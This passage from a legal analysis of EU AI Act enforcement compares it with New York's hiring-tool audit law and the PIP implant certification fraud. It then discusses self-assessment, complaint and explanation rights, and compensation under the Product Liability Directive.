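The rest did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, and an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Employers with poor results also had a reason not to publish them, since rejected applicants could use the figures in a discrimination claim.

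Official enforcement did little to clear this up. The city's consumer agency relied largely on complaints, and the New York State comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received only two in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The New York law shows the risks of vague scope and passive enforcement more than the risks of precise calculations. The AI Act avoids some of that law's problems because it also places duties on providers, sets much larger fines and makes providers register a claimed exemption. But companies that wrongly think their systems are not on the high-risk list can go as unnoticed as the New York employers did, and an authority that waits for complaints may receive very few.

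The breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are better evidence about box-ticking. The French company filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women in some 65 countries received PIP implants. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had approved PIP's quality management system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures.

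Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left their liability to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. But in other cases, Germany's highest civil court held in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body for breaching its duties, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

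The affair shows that a certifier can follow its procedure and still miss a fraud that checking the purchase records might have revealed. The same could happen under the AI Act if a provider showed the notified body one version of its software and sold another. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits, whereas the AI Act provides for periodic audits without expressly requiring any to be unannounced.

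In one respect, AI systems are easier to check from outside than implants. An inspector had to cut open an implant to test the gel, but an authority can buy access to recruitment software and send it thousands of invented applications. The authority would then see how the product on sale behaves, whatever the provider has written in its files. The provider could try to make its software detect such tests, but that would be harder if the authority bought access anonymously.

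### Self-assessment and its critics

Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will not deal with a notified body. In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), Nathalie Smuha and the legal scholar Karen Yeung argue that the Act relies too much on companies' assessments of their own products, because the company profiting from a system judges its risks, usually with the help of standards that industry has shaped. Like Gornet and Maxwell, they doubt that methods from product safety law can establish whether a system respects people's rights.

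Defenders of self-assessment can reply that outside checks are expensive and that few certifiers know much about AI. Requiring a certificate for every exam-scoring or recruitment tool would cause long queues and favour large companies. The PIP affair also casts doubt on whether outside certifiers reliably protect the public, particularly when the manufacturer chooses and pays them. And self-assessment leaves evidence, because the provider must document its tests and sign a declaration for which an authority can hold it responsible.

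These are good reasons not to demand a notified body for every system, but they hold only if authorities read the documents. The small company that saves €200,000 by skipping its tests can safely sign a false declaration if no one asks for the results. Smuha and Yeung's criticism is therefore most convincing for countries with weak authorities or none. Inspecting a random sample of self-assessed systems every year would be a cheaper remedy than certifying every system, and no provider could be sure of avoiding inspection.

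The same problem arises with general-purpose models. The open letter of November 2026 objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about a model's computing use and evaluation scores. The 10^25 threshold is exact, but enforcing it depends on trusting the provider's figure if the Commission cannot check it.

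### Complaints and explanations

People who suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office about the systems it supervises. The Office has opened an online complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Under Article 85, authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR goes further by letting people sue a data protection authority that does not handle their complaint.

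Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but it may be of little use until December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply.

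The requirement for "clear and meaningful" explanations is also open-ended, but a GDPR case gives some idea of what courts may expect. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her personal data had been used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

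Such an explanation can support a discrimination claim. In *Meister* (2012), an engineer suspected that a German company had rejected her because of her sex, age and origin, and asked whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice found that she had no right to this information, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count against it. A rejected applicant with rights under Article 86 could at least learn how much the software's ranking mattered, but not how the software had treated the other applicants.

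### Claims for compensation

Injured people must seek compensation under laws other than the AI Act. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

Suppose hospital software wrongly gives a patient with a heart attack low priority, and the delay damages her heart. She must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Under the Directive, if her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that a defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court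 can presume them. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if she proves that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. How easily she can prove a breach depends largely on the type of norm. If the law required such software to recognise at least 95% of heart attacks, tests showing that it recognised only 90% would be enough to prove one. Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of accuracy, so she would first need experts to establish what level was appropriate, which is close to proving the defect itself. She also cannot rely on Article 15 for conduct before it starts to apply.

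If the 95% figure appears only in a harmonised standard, missing it does not trigger the presumption, because the standard is voluntary. The figure would still be useful evidence of what a careful manufacturer could achieve. Following the standard does not fully protect the manufacturer. The Directive excuses defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but a manufacturer that could lawfully have chosen another method would struggle to use that defence. A court would probably treat compliance as evidence in the manufacturer's favour, but the patient could argue that the standard was too weak.

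The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not support a claim on their own. A woman rejected by biased recruitment software can therefore rarely claim under the Directive, although Article 10 of the AI Act is meant to protect people like her.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. A breach of some of the AI Act's requirements could have counted as fault, which would have given claimants a reason to look for breaches that authorities had missed.

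In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Companies had argued that the new Product Liability Directive was enough and that another law would add uncertainty. That argument is reasonable for the heart patient but not for the job applicant. Some members of Parliament have since proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act. Until legislators agree on such provisions, the applicant has to sue under equality or data protection law, often with little evidence beyond the employer's explanation.
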